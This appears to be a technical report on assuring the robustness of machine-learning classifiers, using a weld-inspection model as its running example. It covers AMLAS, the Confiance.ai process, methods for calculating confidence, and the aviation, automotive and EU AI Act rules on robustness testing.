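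Stage 3 has four criteria for data. Relevance is how well the data match the real environment and system, and accuracy concerns errors in collection and labelling. Balance concerns the number of samples in each class, and completeness is how well the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement. In the stop-sign example, the engineers want samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage. The stated ranges produce 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some could never occur. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that completeness becomes difficult to achieve as the number of combinations grows.

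### Keeping the verification data separate

AMLAS separates its test data much like the two weld test sets recommended earlier. The developers train and tune models on the development data and compare candidates on the internal test data. They never see the verification data, which the verification team uses only on a model the developers consider fit for release. The verification log must record how the team kept these data from the developers.

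The verification set also has a different make-up, since it must be accurate and relevant but doesn't have to be balanced or complete. Paterson and colleagues want engineers to collect it with an "adversarial mindset" and include many difficult but realistic cases, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light. If the results are unclear, the engineers collect more data. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network that predicts stopping distances and behaves safely at all but three of the tested values. The engineers may need more data around those three points to find the exact conditions that cause the failures.

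This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the error rate in the test can differ from the rate in use. Suppose half of the 400 defective test welds are on thin seams, which account for 10% of defects on the line, and all 3 misses are on thin seams. The miss rate is 0.75% in the test set, but 0.15% when the engineers weight each seam type by its share of defects on the line. The factory needs the weighted rate to check whether it meets its limit of 10 defective welds per 100,000. The robustness report should therefore give a separate result and margin of error for each seam type.

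The top goal in the verification pattern is that the model satisfies a particular ML safety requirement. Engineers have to show that the verification was independent of development, and then support the goal with testing, formal proof or both. If they use testing, they need to show that:

- the results meet the requirement
- the test data are sufficient to verify the intent of the requirement in the operating context
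- the test platform is sufficiently similar to the operational one.

In the weld argument, G4 belongs under the second of these headings. The AMLAS pattern makes it harder to forget, because the engineers can't complete the argument with test results alone.

Engineers who use a proof have to justify that the formal property captures the intent of the requirement, and that the formal model represents both the network and its environment. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a proof that an image keeps its label if its pixel values change by less than 0.06. A user learns little from such a proof about robustness in rain.

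For fog, Paterson and colleagues use DeepCert, which combines a model of the fog with the neural network. In their illustrative result, the detector stops meeting its requirement when the fog level exceeds 0.5. If normal fog never reaches that level, the engineers can argue that the detector is robust to it. They still have to relate 0.5 to real fog, and the proof covers only the images in the verification set. The weld factory should therefore not rely on proof alone, even though the AMLAS pattern would allow it with a justification.

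### AMLAS and the Confiance.ai loop compared

AMLAS and the Confiance.ai loop differ mainly in where engineers start. AMLAS begins with the safety requirements of the whole system and continues through fixed stages, so a team following it has to consider the data, the training and the deployment. The Confiance.ai loop can start with any exchange item and any property. This suits a company that already has a process model and wants to add an argument for robustness, but the company could easily overlook a property that nobody picked.

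AMLAS also requires independent verification. The six steps of the loop don't mention it, and Confiance.ai's process model assigns the robustness test to the ML algorithm engineer. However, Confiance.ai's models show who is responsible for each activity, while the AMLAS diagrams show what each activity uses and produces but not who is responsible. An organisation can combine the two by using the AMLAS verification pattern as the generic argument in step 3 of the loop, adding independence as a required property of the test dataset, and naming someone other than the developers to run the test.

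Both methods still require a wider safety case. AMLAS explicitly assumes that the system safety requirements are correct, and leaves the evidence for this to the argument for the whole system. Paterson and colleagues also list open questions, including how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to monitor whether the evidence remains valid.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, argue that traditional safety cases depend on systems with precise specifications and predictable behaviour, but developers often discover what a generative AI model can do only after training it. A supplier may also update such a model without the system owner's control. The weld model is easier to handle because its task is narrow and the factory can keep using a fixed version. If the factory rented a model over the internet, its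 contract would need to prevent unannounced updates, because the test report applies only to the version tested.

Lee and colleagues propose software that updates the safety case after each round of design or testing. This would be useful for marking old results as out of date when the developers retrain a weld model every quarter. Someone would still have to decide whether the new results are good enough.

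### Arguing from design or from verification

An argument from verification supports robustness with checks on the finished model. An argument from design supports it with the way developers built the model. One example is Lipschitz training, which limits how quickly a network's outputs can change. If f(x) is one of the network's scores for a photograph x, the developers ensure that

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

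for any two photographs, where L is the limit and the distance is Euclidean. Suppose the highest score exceeds the next by a margin m. A perturbation of size d can lower the highest score by at most Ld and raise the other by at most Ld, so the label can't change if d is less than m/(2L).

If L is 0.01, the score for KO is 0.8 and the next score is 0.2, the label cannot change for any Euclidean distance below 0.6/0.02 = 30 grey levels. In a photograph of 100 by 100 pixels, noise that typically changes each pixel by 0.3 levels produces a distance of about 30. A failing lamp that lowers every pixel by 41 levels produces a distance of 4,100. The design therefore gives useful protection against very faint sensor noise but does not support the claim about dimming.

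An important advantage of this kind of guarantee is that it applies to photographs that nobody has collected yet. The inspection station could calculate m/(2L) for every new weld and return UNKNOWN if the result was too small. If the developers retrain the model with the same limit, this part of the argument remains valid, but the engineers have to repeat every test.

However, a programming error during training could leave the finished network with a higher L than intended, so even an argument from design needs some verification of the finished network. A low L doesn't make a model good, either, since a network that always returns OK can have an L of 0.

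People may also read too much into the word "guarantee". Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. They are concerned that practitioners have no clear criteria for evaluating certification schemes and that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create security risks. In an assurance case, engineers can make misunderstanding less likely by stating the norm and the radius in the goal. For the weld model, "the label can't change within a Euclidean distance of 30 grey levels" is much less likely to mislead an assessor than "the model is certified robust".

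For dimming, the factory should rely mainly on verification. Lipschitz training is still worth considering for small, unpredictable changes, because the engineers could never list them all.

### Can a good process show that a product is safe?

A common objection to process models is that a team can follow every step and still produce an unsafe product. If the weld model misses 10 of 400 defective welds, its miss rate is 2.5%, which exceeds the 2% limit however well the test is documented. *A Geometric Perspective on ML Safety Assurance* makes the related argument that neither process-based assurance nor safety monitors will be enough on their own to achieve error rates of around 10⁻⁵ or lower.

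Testing individual samples isn't a practical way to demonstrate such rates either. To show a miss rate below 10⁻⁵ with 95% confidence, the weld factory would need to test about 300,000 defective welds without missing one. At the present defect rate, it would have to produce 30 million welds to collect them. The paper therefore proposes adding checks that cover whole volumes of the input space instead of separate points. It presents these checks as a research proposal, so a factory can't yet use them in place of a test.

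The reply to the objection is that evidence about the product depends on the process that produced it. Suppose an assessor discovers that 100 of the 400 test welds were also in the training data, and that the model classified all 100 correctly. Only the other 300 welds now count. With 3 misses among them, the upper bound rises from 1.9% to about 2.6%, and the model no longer passes. The assessor changed the verdict using only the data engineer's records, while the model and its answers stayed the same.

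The objection and the reply are both right. Process evidence can't replace a measurement of the model, and a measurement is worth little without a trustworthy record of how it was made. In the weld argument, G2 needs both G3, which the test result supports, and G5, which the records support. GSN also has a marker called the assurance claim point, where engineers can attach a separate argument for why one part of the case supports another. Process evidence fits well there because readers won't mistake it for evidence that the model is accurate.

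### Calculating confidence

A decision-maker with a complete argument must still judge how much confidence to place in its claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that safety cases generally make claims that are either true or false, without giving a level of confidence. Several methods calculate a numerical confidence level.

Many of these methods divide confidence into three parts that add up to 1. Belief (b) is the weight of evidence that a claim is true, disbelief (d) is the weight of evidence that it is false, and uncertainty (u) is the weight that the evidence assigns to neither. If an engineer has no evidence about G4, its values are b = 0, d = 0 and u = 1. If paired photographs showed clearly that the software's dimming was unrealistic, d would be close to 1. The three values distinguish a complete lack of evidence from strong evidence on each side,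 whereas a single probability could be 0.5 in both cases.

*Uncertainty in Assurance Case Pattern for Machine Learning* (Idmessaoud, Farges and colleagues, 2024) applies such a calculation to templates for assurance cases. At the start of a project there is no trained model to test, only a template with alternative branches, and many techniques for robust ML are new. Experts judge the uncertainty in words and numbers, and the method calculates its effect on the whole argument. The product owner can then compare the branches before choosing a technique.

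Confiance.ai has published values of belief (b) and disbelief (d) for Lipschitz training, certified training and randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Uncertainty is 1 − b − d. The last column gives the range from b, which counts all the uncertainty against the claim, to 1 − d, which counts it all in favour.

| Technique | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Range |
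| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lipschitz training | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 to 0.99 |
| Certified training | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.89 to 0.99 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.78 to 0.98 |

Lipschitz training ranks first, but the ranges overlap almost completely. The experts had hardly any evidence against randomised smoothing. Its lower belief comes mainly from greater uncertainty, which further research might remove.

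These values rest on expert inputs, not on measured failure rates. A belief of 0.92 therefore doesn't mean that 92% of Lipschitz-trained models are robust, let alone that a particular weld model has a 92% chance of being safe. The ranking is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. Suppose one of the inputs behind the 0.92 was 0.95. In a method that multiplies beliefs, lowering that input to 0.90 would reduce the result to 0.87, below the value for certified training.

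### How the calculation moves up the argument

Herd and colleagues use subjective logic, a form of probability theory that works with belief, disbelief and uncertainty. When there are observations to count, with r in favour of a claim and s against it, they calculate

b = r/(r + s + 2), d = s/(r + s + 2), u = 2/(r + s + 2).

The uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate. By this formula, an uncertainty of 0.07 corresponds to about 27 observations, 0.10 to 18, and 0.20 to 8. Confiance.ai's experts didn't count observations this way, but the conversion shows roughly how much evidence such figures would imply.

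The meaning of the belief depends on what the engineer counts. For the dim-light test, r = 397 and s = 3 give a belief of 0.99 that the model will classify the next defective weld correctly. This is different from a belief that the model meets the requirement. If the factory removed the ultrasonic check and the limit fell to 1%, the formula would still return 0.99, although the test would no longer support the claim. To calculate a belief that the model meets the requirement, the engineer would count earlier models that passed the same kind of test and then met their requirement on the line. If the factory had five of these and no exceptions, the belief would be only 0.71.

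The calculation then moves from the evidence to the goals above it. Each step in an argument can also be doubtful, so Herd and colleagues assign values to the steps as well. In their example, they give the conclusion of each step a belief of 0.95 if its premise is true, and full disbelief if the premise is false. A solution with a belief of 0.90 and no disbelief then gives its goal a belief of 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The remaining 0.145 is uncertainty.

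Herd and colleagues' example has three solutions and several levels of goals. With perfect evidence for all three solutions, belief in the top goal is 0.86, because each link adds some doubt. With mixed evidence, belief is 0.74, disbelief is 0.05 and uncertainty is 0.21. They also compare their method with earlier work by Idmessaoud and colleagues, in which experts judge how well each premise supports the conclusion alone and how well all the premises support it together. That method requires experts to supply more values.

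### Why the numbers need caution

The choice of formula can matter a great deal. Suppose an engineer has full belief in G3 and no evidence for G4, and wants the belief that both are true. Subjective logic gives each claim a base rate, a probability to assume without evidence, and the usual value is 0.5. With that value, the rule Herd and colleagues use becomes

b = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂)/3,

where the subscripts refer to the two claims. The result is one-third, even though nobody has any evidence that the darkened photographs are realistic. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) instead multiplies the confidence in all the claims that evidence directly supports. If the engineer enters zero for G4, the result is zero. For a safety-critical system, zero is the better answer, and an engineer using subjective logic can also get it by setting the base rate of an unsupported claim to 0.

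Multiplying the confidence in each claim lowers the total as claims are added. Ten claims with a confidence of 0.95 each give a total of 0.60, and twenty give 0.36. An engineer who splits an argument into smaller claims to make it clearer may then make the system seem less trustworthy. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes researchers who moved to a different kind of logic partly because multiplying fractions exaggerated or weakened confidence. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) had already criticised earlier methods for using formulas without justifying them.

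Overlapping evidence can also make confidence look too high. Suppose two tests each give a belief of 0.80 and an uncertainty of 0.20. Combining them by subjective logic's rule for independent sources raises the belief to 0.89, but if both tests use the same photographs, this counts much of the evidence twice. Averaging would keep the belief at 0.80. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that evidence for ML often isn't independent, because several metrics may come from the same dataset or model.

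They also report that practitioners rarely use these methods, mainly because of the extra effort and the lack of guidance. One response is to avoid precise numbers. *Certus* (2025) proposes a dedicated language for assessing confidence, in which engineers can use phrases such as "very high belief". This reflects the vagueness of expert judgements better, although people still have to agree on what "very high" means.

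The calculation is most useful for deciding what to do next. Suppose the engineers assign a confidence of 0.95 to G3, 0.50 to G4 and 0.95 to G5, and multiply these to get 0.45. If they test more welds and raise G3 to 0.99, the product rises only to 0.47. If they photograph welds under dimmed lamps and the results raise G4 to 0.90, the product rises to 0.81. The difference between 0.47 and 0.81 is large enough that the engineers can be fairly sure the photographs should come first, even if each estimate is somewhat wrong. An assessor still shouldn't treat 0.81 as the probability that the model is robust.

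## What aviation, automotive and European rules ask for

In a regulated industry, an assessor also compares the assurance case with rules from outside the company. At the end of 2026, most of the rules on robustness are voluntary standards, guidance or drafts. The EU's AI Act is law, but its robustness requirement for high-risk systems doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. None of these documents specifies how much loss of performance is acceptable, so the company has to set that limit itself.

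### The draft aviation standard

The standards bodies EUROCAE (Europe) and SAE International (United States) are writing a joint standard for ML in aircraft and air traffic control, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Confiance.ai's modellers worked from an earlier draft, numbered AS 6983.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) presents the seventh draft of a standard whose first issue will cover only models that developers train on labelled examples and then leave unchanged in service. Aviation engineers give each function a design assurance level based on the worst effect of its failure, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor). Applicants can use the first issue only for functions at levels C and D. That might include a camera system that helps pilots find the runway, but not one that lands the aircraft without them.

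Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the draft's processes resemble the W cycle. Engineers first write requirements for the "ML constituent", which is the model together with the processing of its inputs and outputs. They then prepare the data and train the model. Validation checks that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification checks the datasets and the trained model against them. Finally, the engineers show that the model keeps its performance in the aircraft's own hardware and software. They have to test the integrated system because testing software or hardware items separately can't show this.

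A robustness evaluation belongs in the verification step and should be repeated after implementation. Its main input is a requirement that engineers derive at system level, and they must produce more evidence when a failure would affect safety more seriously. The presentation doesn't specify whether someone other than the developers must run the evaluation.

Under the draft, a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, although engineers may attach reports of open problems. Awadid and Robert's result of "slightly greater" than the tolerance does not clearly fit either category. Suppose a runway detector passes in light fog but narrowly fails in the thicker fog that its requirement covers. The applicant has the same options as the weld factory after a failed test, and can also ask the authority to accept the weakness as an open problem.

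SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments from 1 August to mid-September 2025, and the committee at that time hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee expects to publish the accompanying use cases by the end of June 2027, so the first applicants may have to apply the standard for six months without official worked examples.

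Even after publication, ED-324 will be voluntary. Most of its practical force would come from aviation authorities recognising it as a way to show compliance, as they did with DO-178C for conventional software. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, worries that the standard will come too late for its own rulemaking. They also report that the FAA, the US authority, objects that the draft emphasises development processes over evaluation of the deployed product.

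The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for six characteristics of the trained model and to show that the deployed system meets them. One characteristic is sensitivity, the change in output when an input is perturbed. A robustness test provides this evidence about the product if engineers repeat it on the deployed version.

### EASA's guidance and its proposed rules

EASA has published its own guidance since 2021 as a series of concept papers. Their central idea is learning assurance: planned actions to show that engineers have found and corrected the errors in a data-driven learning process. The resulting model must perform as required, and it must be sufficiently robust and generalise sufficiently to new data. The table lists the objectives that matter most for a robustness evaluation, with examples for an invented runway detector.

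| Objective | What the applicant has to do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Define performance metrics and check the model against them on independent data | Measure missed runways on flights that the developers did not use |
| LM-04 | Put a number on how far performance may fall on new data | Show that at most 3.7% of runways are missed in normal conditions |
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define the quality the data must have, then verify the data | Check the labels and the recorded visibility |
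| DM-08, LM-16 | Show that the data and the verification cover the whole domain of use | Include low sun, haze and every approach angle |
| LM-06 | Document any conversion of the model and show that it does no harm | Repeat the fog test on the aircraft's computer |

For LM-04, engineers can use a generalisation bound. If a model has an error rate ê on n independent test images, its true error rate e satisfies

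e ≤ ê + √( ln(1/α) / (2n) )

with a confidence of 1 − α. Suppose the detector misses 1% of 2,000 runways. At 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and the square root is about 0.027, so the true miss rate is at most 3.7%. Narrowing the margin from 2.7 points to half a point would require about 60,000 images.

This bound applies only if the new images come from the same mix of conditions as the test images. If the test set contains no fog, the 3.7% does not apply to foggy images. Bezzecchi and colleagues therefore also count resilience to noise and small perturbations, and behaviour in adverse situations, as part of robustness.

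The coverage objective is probably the hardest to meet. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that the domain of use contains no safety gaps, and suggests dividing the range of conditions into boxes. If engineers describe the runway detector's domain by distance, height, sideways offset, visibility and sun angle, with ten intervals for each, they get 100,000 boxes and would need 3 million images to have 30 per box. Two more conditions, such as rain and runway lighting, would raise the number of boxes to 10 million. Some combinations can never occur, and software can generate images for others, but the engineers must then show that those images are realistic.

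*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concludes that statistical testing alone can't meet EASA's objectives, because no finite test set proves correctness over a large input space. This is true if an applicant has to show that the model never fails, but EASA's generalisation objective requires a quantified bound, which allows for some errors. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect a mixture of extensive testing and theoretical analysis, and say EASA is still exploring formal methods.

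An applicant must also document how each version of the model was produced, from the raw data to the final training run. If the hardware or software that runs the model changes, an impact analysis must identify which objectives to reassess. The earlier joint work by EASA and Daedalean included independent verification of the data and the learning, whereas LM-02 and LM-05 concern the independence of the datasets. An applicant would be wise to provide both kinds of independence.

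EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, says that an AI-based tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently checks its output. If a safety activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. A team that uses a neural network to generate foggy images would therefore have to check the images or qualify the generator.

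The concept papers are guidance, but EASA applies their content by attaching special conditions to individual approvals, which an applicant must meet to have its product certified. Like the draft standard, EASA initially accepts only models trained offline on labelled data, and only below levels A and B.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported a three-month comment period. The specifications are generic, but EASA told Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that a second proposal would link them to existing aviation regulations. Unmanned Airspace reported that EASA planned the second proposal for 2026.

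EASA (2026) took comments until 12 August on a third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. In September 2026, the agency still described this issue and NPA 2025-07 as proposals. A company that applies for approval now therefore has to agree with EASA on the robustness evidence for each project.

### Road vehicles

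The main document on the safety of AI in cars is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles – Safety and artificial intelligence*, which was published in 2024 and is voluntary. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard but must later convert into one or withdraw. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, also lists ISO/PAS 8800 in a report on characterising AI.

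ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers hazards where nothing is broken but the function isn't good enough, such as when a working camera system misses a pedestrian at dusk. Poor robustness usually causes the second kind of hazard.

For a robustness evaluation, the specification's most important requirement is that the test be linked to vehicle safety. Engineers derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's, specify the datasets, verify and validate the system, and analyse the remaining errors. The results go into an assurance argument, and the company keeps collecting evidence after the car is on the road. The specification also covers confidence in development tools, which could include perturbation software. ISO 26262 already requires independent reviews for the more critical functions,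 so a carmaker can use the same reviewers for the robustness report.

The German car industry's association, VDA, published Automotive SPICE 4.0 in 2023. Assessors use it to rate how capably a supplier carries out each development process, on a scale from 0 to 5. It isn't law, but carmakers often write a minimum rating into their contracts.

Version 4.0 added four processes for ML, which cover requirements, architecture, training and model testing, along with a supporting process for data management. Robustness appears as an example of a measure that the requirements may include. In the testing process, the supplier:

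- writes a test approach with scenarios, expected results, and criteria for starting and ending the test
- assembles a test set that contains no training data
- tests the trained model
- produces the version for the vehicle and tests that too
- links the tests to the requirements and reports the results.

These practices closely match Confiance.ai's process. They include the test after deployment as a normal part of the work, whereas ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 only recommends it. The supplier's quality assurance must be independent, but the testing process doesn't require a separate test team.

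A good Automotive SPICE rating, like other process evidence, can't replace measuring the model. A carmaker therefore needs both Automotive SPICE, to judge how the supplier works, and ISO/PAS 8800, to judge whether the evidence supports the safety of the vehicle.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems. Under Article 15, providers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its environment. The Act mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this, so a provider can partly compensate for a weak model through the design of the surrounding system.

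A separate paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples, along with tampering with training data. If a team tests a model against both sensor noise and deliberate attacks, it should report the two results separately, because they are evidence of compliance with different duties.

Other parts of the Act make Article 15 more like a process. Article 9 requires providers to test the system before it goes on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they have defined beforehand. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act gives no values. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to describe the test data and metrics and to include dated, signed test reports. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness the provider tested for.

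The Act doesn't generally require an outside body to repeat the test. For most of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, providers assess their own compliance, so a company could meet the Act's formal requirements with a test that its own developers ran.

### The standard that should explain "appropriate"

The European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including accuracy and robustness. If the Commission has listed such a standard in the EU's Official Journal and a provider follows it, the authorities presume that the provider's system meets the corresponding legal requirement. They can still challenge the system, but the burden of proof shifts to them.

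The standard on robustness will be EN 18229-2. In November 2026, the German standards body DIN still listed it as a draft, prEN 18229-2, in an entry titled *AI trustworthiness framework*, with an issue date of January 2027. The entry's summary covers transparency and doesn't mention robustness, so it was probably carried over from another part of the series.

If the draft appears in January, CEN and CENELEC will have only 11 months to deal with comments, approve the text and publish it before the first high-risk duties apply. The Commission also needs time to review the standard before listing it. Until the standard is listed, a provider can use the draft as a guide, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

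The ISO/IEC standards don't provide that presumption by themselves either. Parts 1 and 2 of the 24029 series and the life-cycle standard 5338 are published. Part 3 had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026, but its publication is unconfirmed, so it is safer to treat it as a draft until ISO's catalogue lists it as published. The Commission says European bodies prefer to adopt international standards, but write new ones where the international text doesn't fit the Act.

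### Spain's guideline

Spain's AI supervision agency has tried to fill the gap. AESIA (2025) published a guideline on robustness that is not legally binding and predates the amendment of the Act described below. It sets out a process of six steps:

1. Set the robustness requirements and choose metrics.
2. Plan experiments, using statistical, empirical or formal methods, or a combination.
3. Run the experiments, and record the datasets and outputs.
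4. Analyse the results against the metrics.
5. Interpret them, both over time and as a whole.
6. Decide whether the system is robust enough, and return to an earlier step if it isn't.

The steps resemble the workflow in ISO/IEC's Part 1, but the guideline describes responsibilities in more detail. The provider runs the evaluation, gives the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) a way to monitor robustness, and tells the deployer if the system can no longer meet its documented level. The deployer needs enough training to notice a decline and report it. The validation and production environments should also be identical, or have mechanisms that can make them so.

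Its examples are less convincing. One concerns software that detects false reports. The provider selects equal numbers of true and false reports, replaces 5% of the words in each at random, and examines how much the output changes. If a replaced word is "not" or the name of a stolen object, the altered report may deserve a different answer. The example includes no check for this and no limit on how many changed answers are acceptable.

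The guideline also requires providers to verify both local and global robustness. In its other example, a system that recommends employees for promotion, the provider finds no suitable formal method and uses statistical and empirical tests instead. These tests can't guarantee robustness for all inputs, as global robustness requires. Most providers should follow the example rather than the requirement, since requiring proof of global robustness would rule out nearly every large model.

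The guideline does not set a pass mark for robustness tests. For now, it is most useful to engineers for its list of records and responsibilities. AESIA plans to update it as standards and the law develop.

### New dates, and the sectors with their own rules

In 2026 the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety laws already regulate.

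Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to aircraft or cars. Annex I of the Act divides EU product laws into two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices and lifts. Section B includes civil aviation, motor vehicles, railways and marine equipment, and Article 2 exempts high-risk AI in these products from nearly all of the Act. Instead, EU lawmakers have to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules for these sectors.

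Article 108 of the AI Act does this for aviation by amending the EU's basic aviation regulation. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act's high-risk requirements, so an aircraft manufacturer will meet them through aviation certification. Articles 107 and 109 similarly amend the EU's motor vehicle regulations. The Act still applies directly to an AI system that a manufacturer uses to recruit staff.

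The weld model probably falls outside all of these duties. It inspects car bodies in a factory, so it isn't a component of the car, and Annex III doesn't list industrial quality control. ISO/PAS 8800 concerns systems installed in vehicles, and Automotive SPICE would apply only if a contract required it. This could change if the model were used differently. For example, if the factory used the results to rate individual welders, the model might count as a system for monitoring workers, which Annex III lists.

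This gap is surprising because a missed defect could injure someone. The carmaker is still responsible for selling safe cars, but no AI-specific rule requires it to test the model in dim light. If it chose to, it could borrow the process from any of the documents described here.

### Would a fixed threshold help?

DO-178C requires more activities and more independence for more critical software, but it sets no limit on how often a program may fail. Numerical limits on failures come from the safety assessment of the aircraft system. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is therefore only partly right to cite DO-178 as proof that complex systems can have the verifiable risk thresholds it criticises AI regulation for lacking.

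A robustness tolerance also has to be derived from the system. The same weld model could tolerate an increase of 0.5 points in missed defects when used alone, and 19.5 points when an ultrasonic check follows it. If a regulator fixed the tolerance at 3 points for every system, it would allow a dangerous design that uses the model alone and forbid a safe one that includes the check.

Regulators could still be much more specific about the evidence they require. They could require the upper confidence bound on the drop, not just the measured drop, to lie within the company's chosen tolerance. Under the current wording of Article 15, a provider could claim an "appropriate" level of robustness after testing either 50 images or 50,000.

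The table matches the steps of Confiance.ai's process to the six documents. It also includes the requirement that comes before those steps and the repeat test and monitoring that come after. "No threshold" means that a document calls for robustness, or allows a company to include it, without stating how much is enough.

| Step | EASA's guidance | Draft ED-324/ARP6983 | ISO/PAS 8800 | Automotive SPICE 4.0 | AI Act | AESIA's guideline |
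| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal force in late 2026 | Binds through conditions on an approval | None, still a draft | Voluntary | Binds through contracts | Law, but high-risk duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Not binding |
| Set the requirement | LM-02; no threshold | Requirements for the ML constituent; no threshold | AI safety requirements; no threshold | ML requirements; no threshold | Articles 9 and 15; no threshold | Step 1; no threshold |
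| Gather the inputs | DM-07 and DM-08 | Data management | Dataset specification | Data management and separate test set | Article 10, on data quality | Steps 1 and 2 |
| Select a tool | Check the output of AI-based tools or qualify them | Applicant's choice | Confidence in tools | Test environment | Provider's choice | Step 2 |
| Perturb the test set | Noise and adverse conditions; no threshold | Part of verification | Part of verification and validation | Test scenarios | Errors, faults and attacks; no threshold | Disturbances that fit the purpose; no threshold |
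| Run and measure | LM-05, on independent data | Verification | Verification and validation | Test of the trained model | Testing before sale | Step 3 |
| Compare with nominal behaviour | Applicant's choice of metric | Applicant's choice of metric | Company's choice of metric | Comparison with expected results | Metrics defined beforehand | Step 4 |
| Decide | Agreement with EASA | Qualified or not qualified | Assurance argument | Criteria for ending the test | Thresholds defined beforehand by the provider | Steps 5 and 6 |
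| Report | Traceable record of each model version | Evidence in proportion to the safety effect | Evidence for the assurance argument | Test summary with links to requirements | Dated and signed reports | Record of experiments and model versions |
| Repeat on the target hardware | LM-06 | Check after implementation | Verification of the integrated system | Test of the deployed model | No separate step | Check of numerical precision |
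| Monitor in use | Operational monitoring | Outside the development process | Measures during operation | Outside the ML processes | Monitoring after sale | Provider supplies the means, deployer reports |

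## What published applications show

A carmaker that adopts a process model for robustness evaluation has to train people, keep the diagrams up to date and fill in more records, so it will want to know whether its evaluations improve. Completed records would show that engineers had applied the process, and favourable interviews would show that they found it useful. To show that it led to better decisions, someone would have to compare it with another way of working. The comparison might show, for instance, that teams using the process more often notice when developers have trained a model on some of the test photographs.

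The published cases mostly show that engineers applied a process. They include some favourable opinions, nearly all from the organisations that built the methods, but no comparison of decisions.

### The Confiance.ai trials

Awadid and Robert report that Confiance.ai evaluated its perturbation process and tools on industrial cases that included welding inspection, demand forecasting and visual industrial control. They withhold the results because the cases are confidential, so outsiders can't learn which models the teams tested, whether any failed, or how often an engineer had to lower the intensity and try again. The forecasting results would be especially interesting because forecasting models predict numbers from a series of past values. Success there would suggest that the process works for more than images.

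Awadid and Robert call the trials "highly valuable" because companies gave feedback and pointed out what needed improvement. The programme then improved some of its tools, including AIMOS. This shows that the trials helped the tool developers, but not that the process helped anyone judge a model. Awadid and Robert describe changes only to tools, so it isn't clear whether any company objected to a step in the process, such as the undefined "slightly greater" deviation.

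When Awadid and colleagues described the method in early 2024, the programme had not yet tried a sequence of activities on one case. On 7 March that year, IRT SystemX announced that Renault's welding case was the first end-to-end evaluation of the method. The Renault trial may have filled this gap, since papers often appear months after they are written. But the announcement mentions only tools for evaluating robustness, explanations and monitoring, and doesn't describe the order of the activities, what passed between them or what the evaluation found.

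Renault had already shown that automatic weld inspection was feasible, but its quality managers were reluctant to use it at stations where an operator checked the welds, especially critical ones. Their reluctance was a reason for the trial, so a good measure of its success would be whether they changed their minds. The announcement doesn't report that they did. The 2025 page for the *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* still describes a human operator doing the inspection, but this is only weak evidence that the trial fell short, because Renault also has legal reasons for keeping the operator.

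IRT SystemX has published results from other companies, both in the announcement and in a later brochure.

| Company | Task | What the engineers used | Reported outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Liquide | Counting gas bottles outdoors by camera | NeuralDE, which removes rain and snow from images and makes night images look like day | Half the counting error at night, over 98% accuracy, and use in production |
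| Thales | Finding objects in aerial images | Synthetic training images and the method's trust scores | Better training data and a checked algorithm, without figures |
| Naval Group and Valeo | Measuring the quality of data | The software library DQM | Both companies added it to their own engineering methods |
| Thales and Safran | Exploring datasets and finding bias | The software tool DebiAI | Tests on several cases, without figures |

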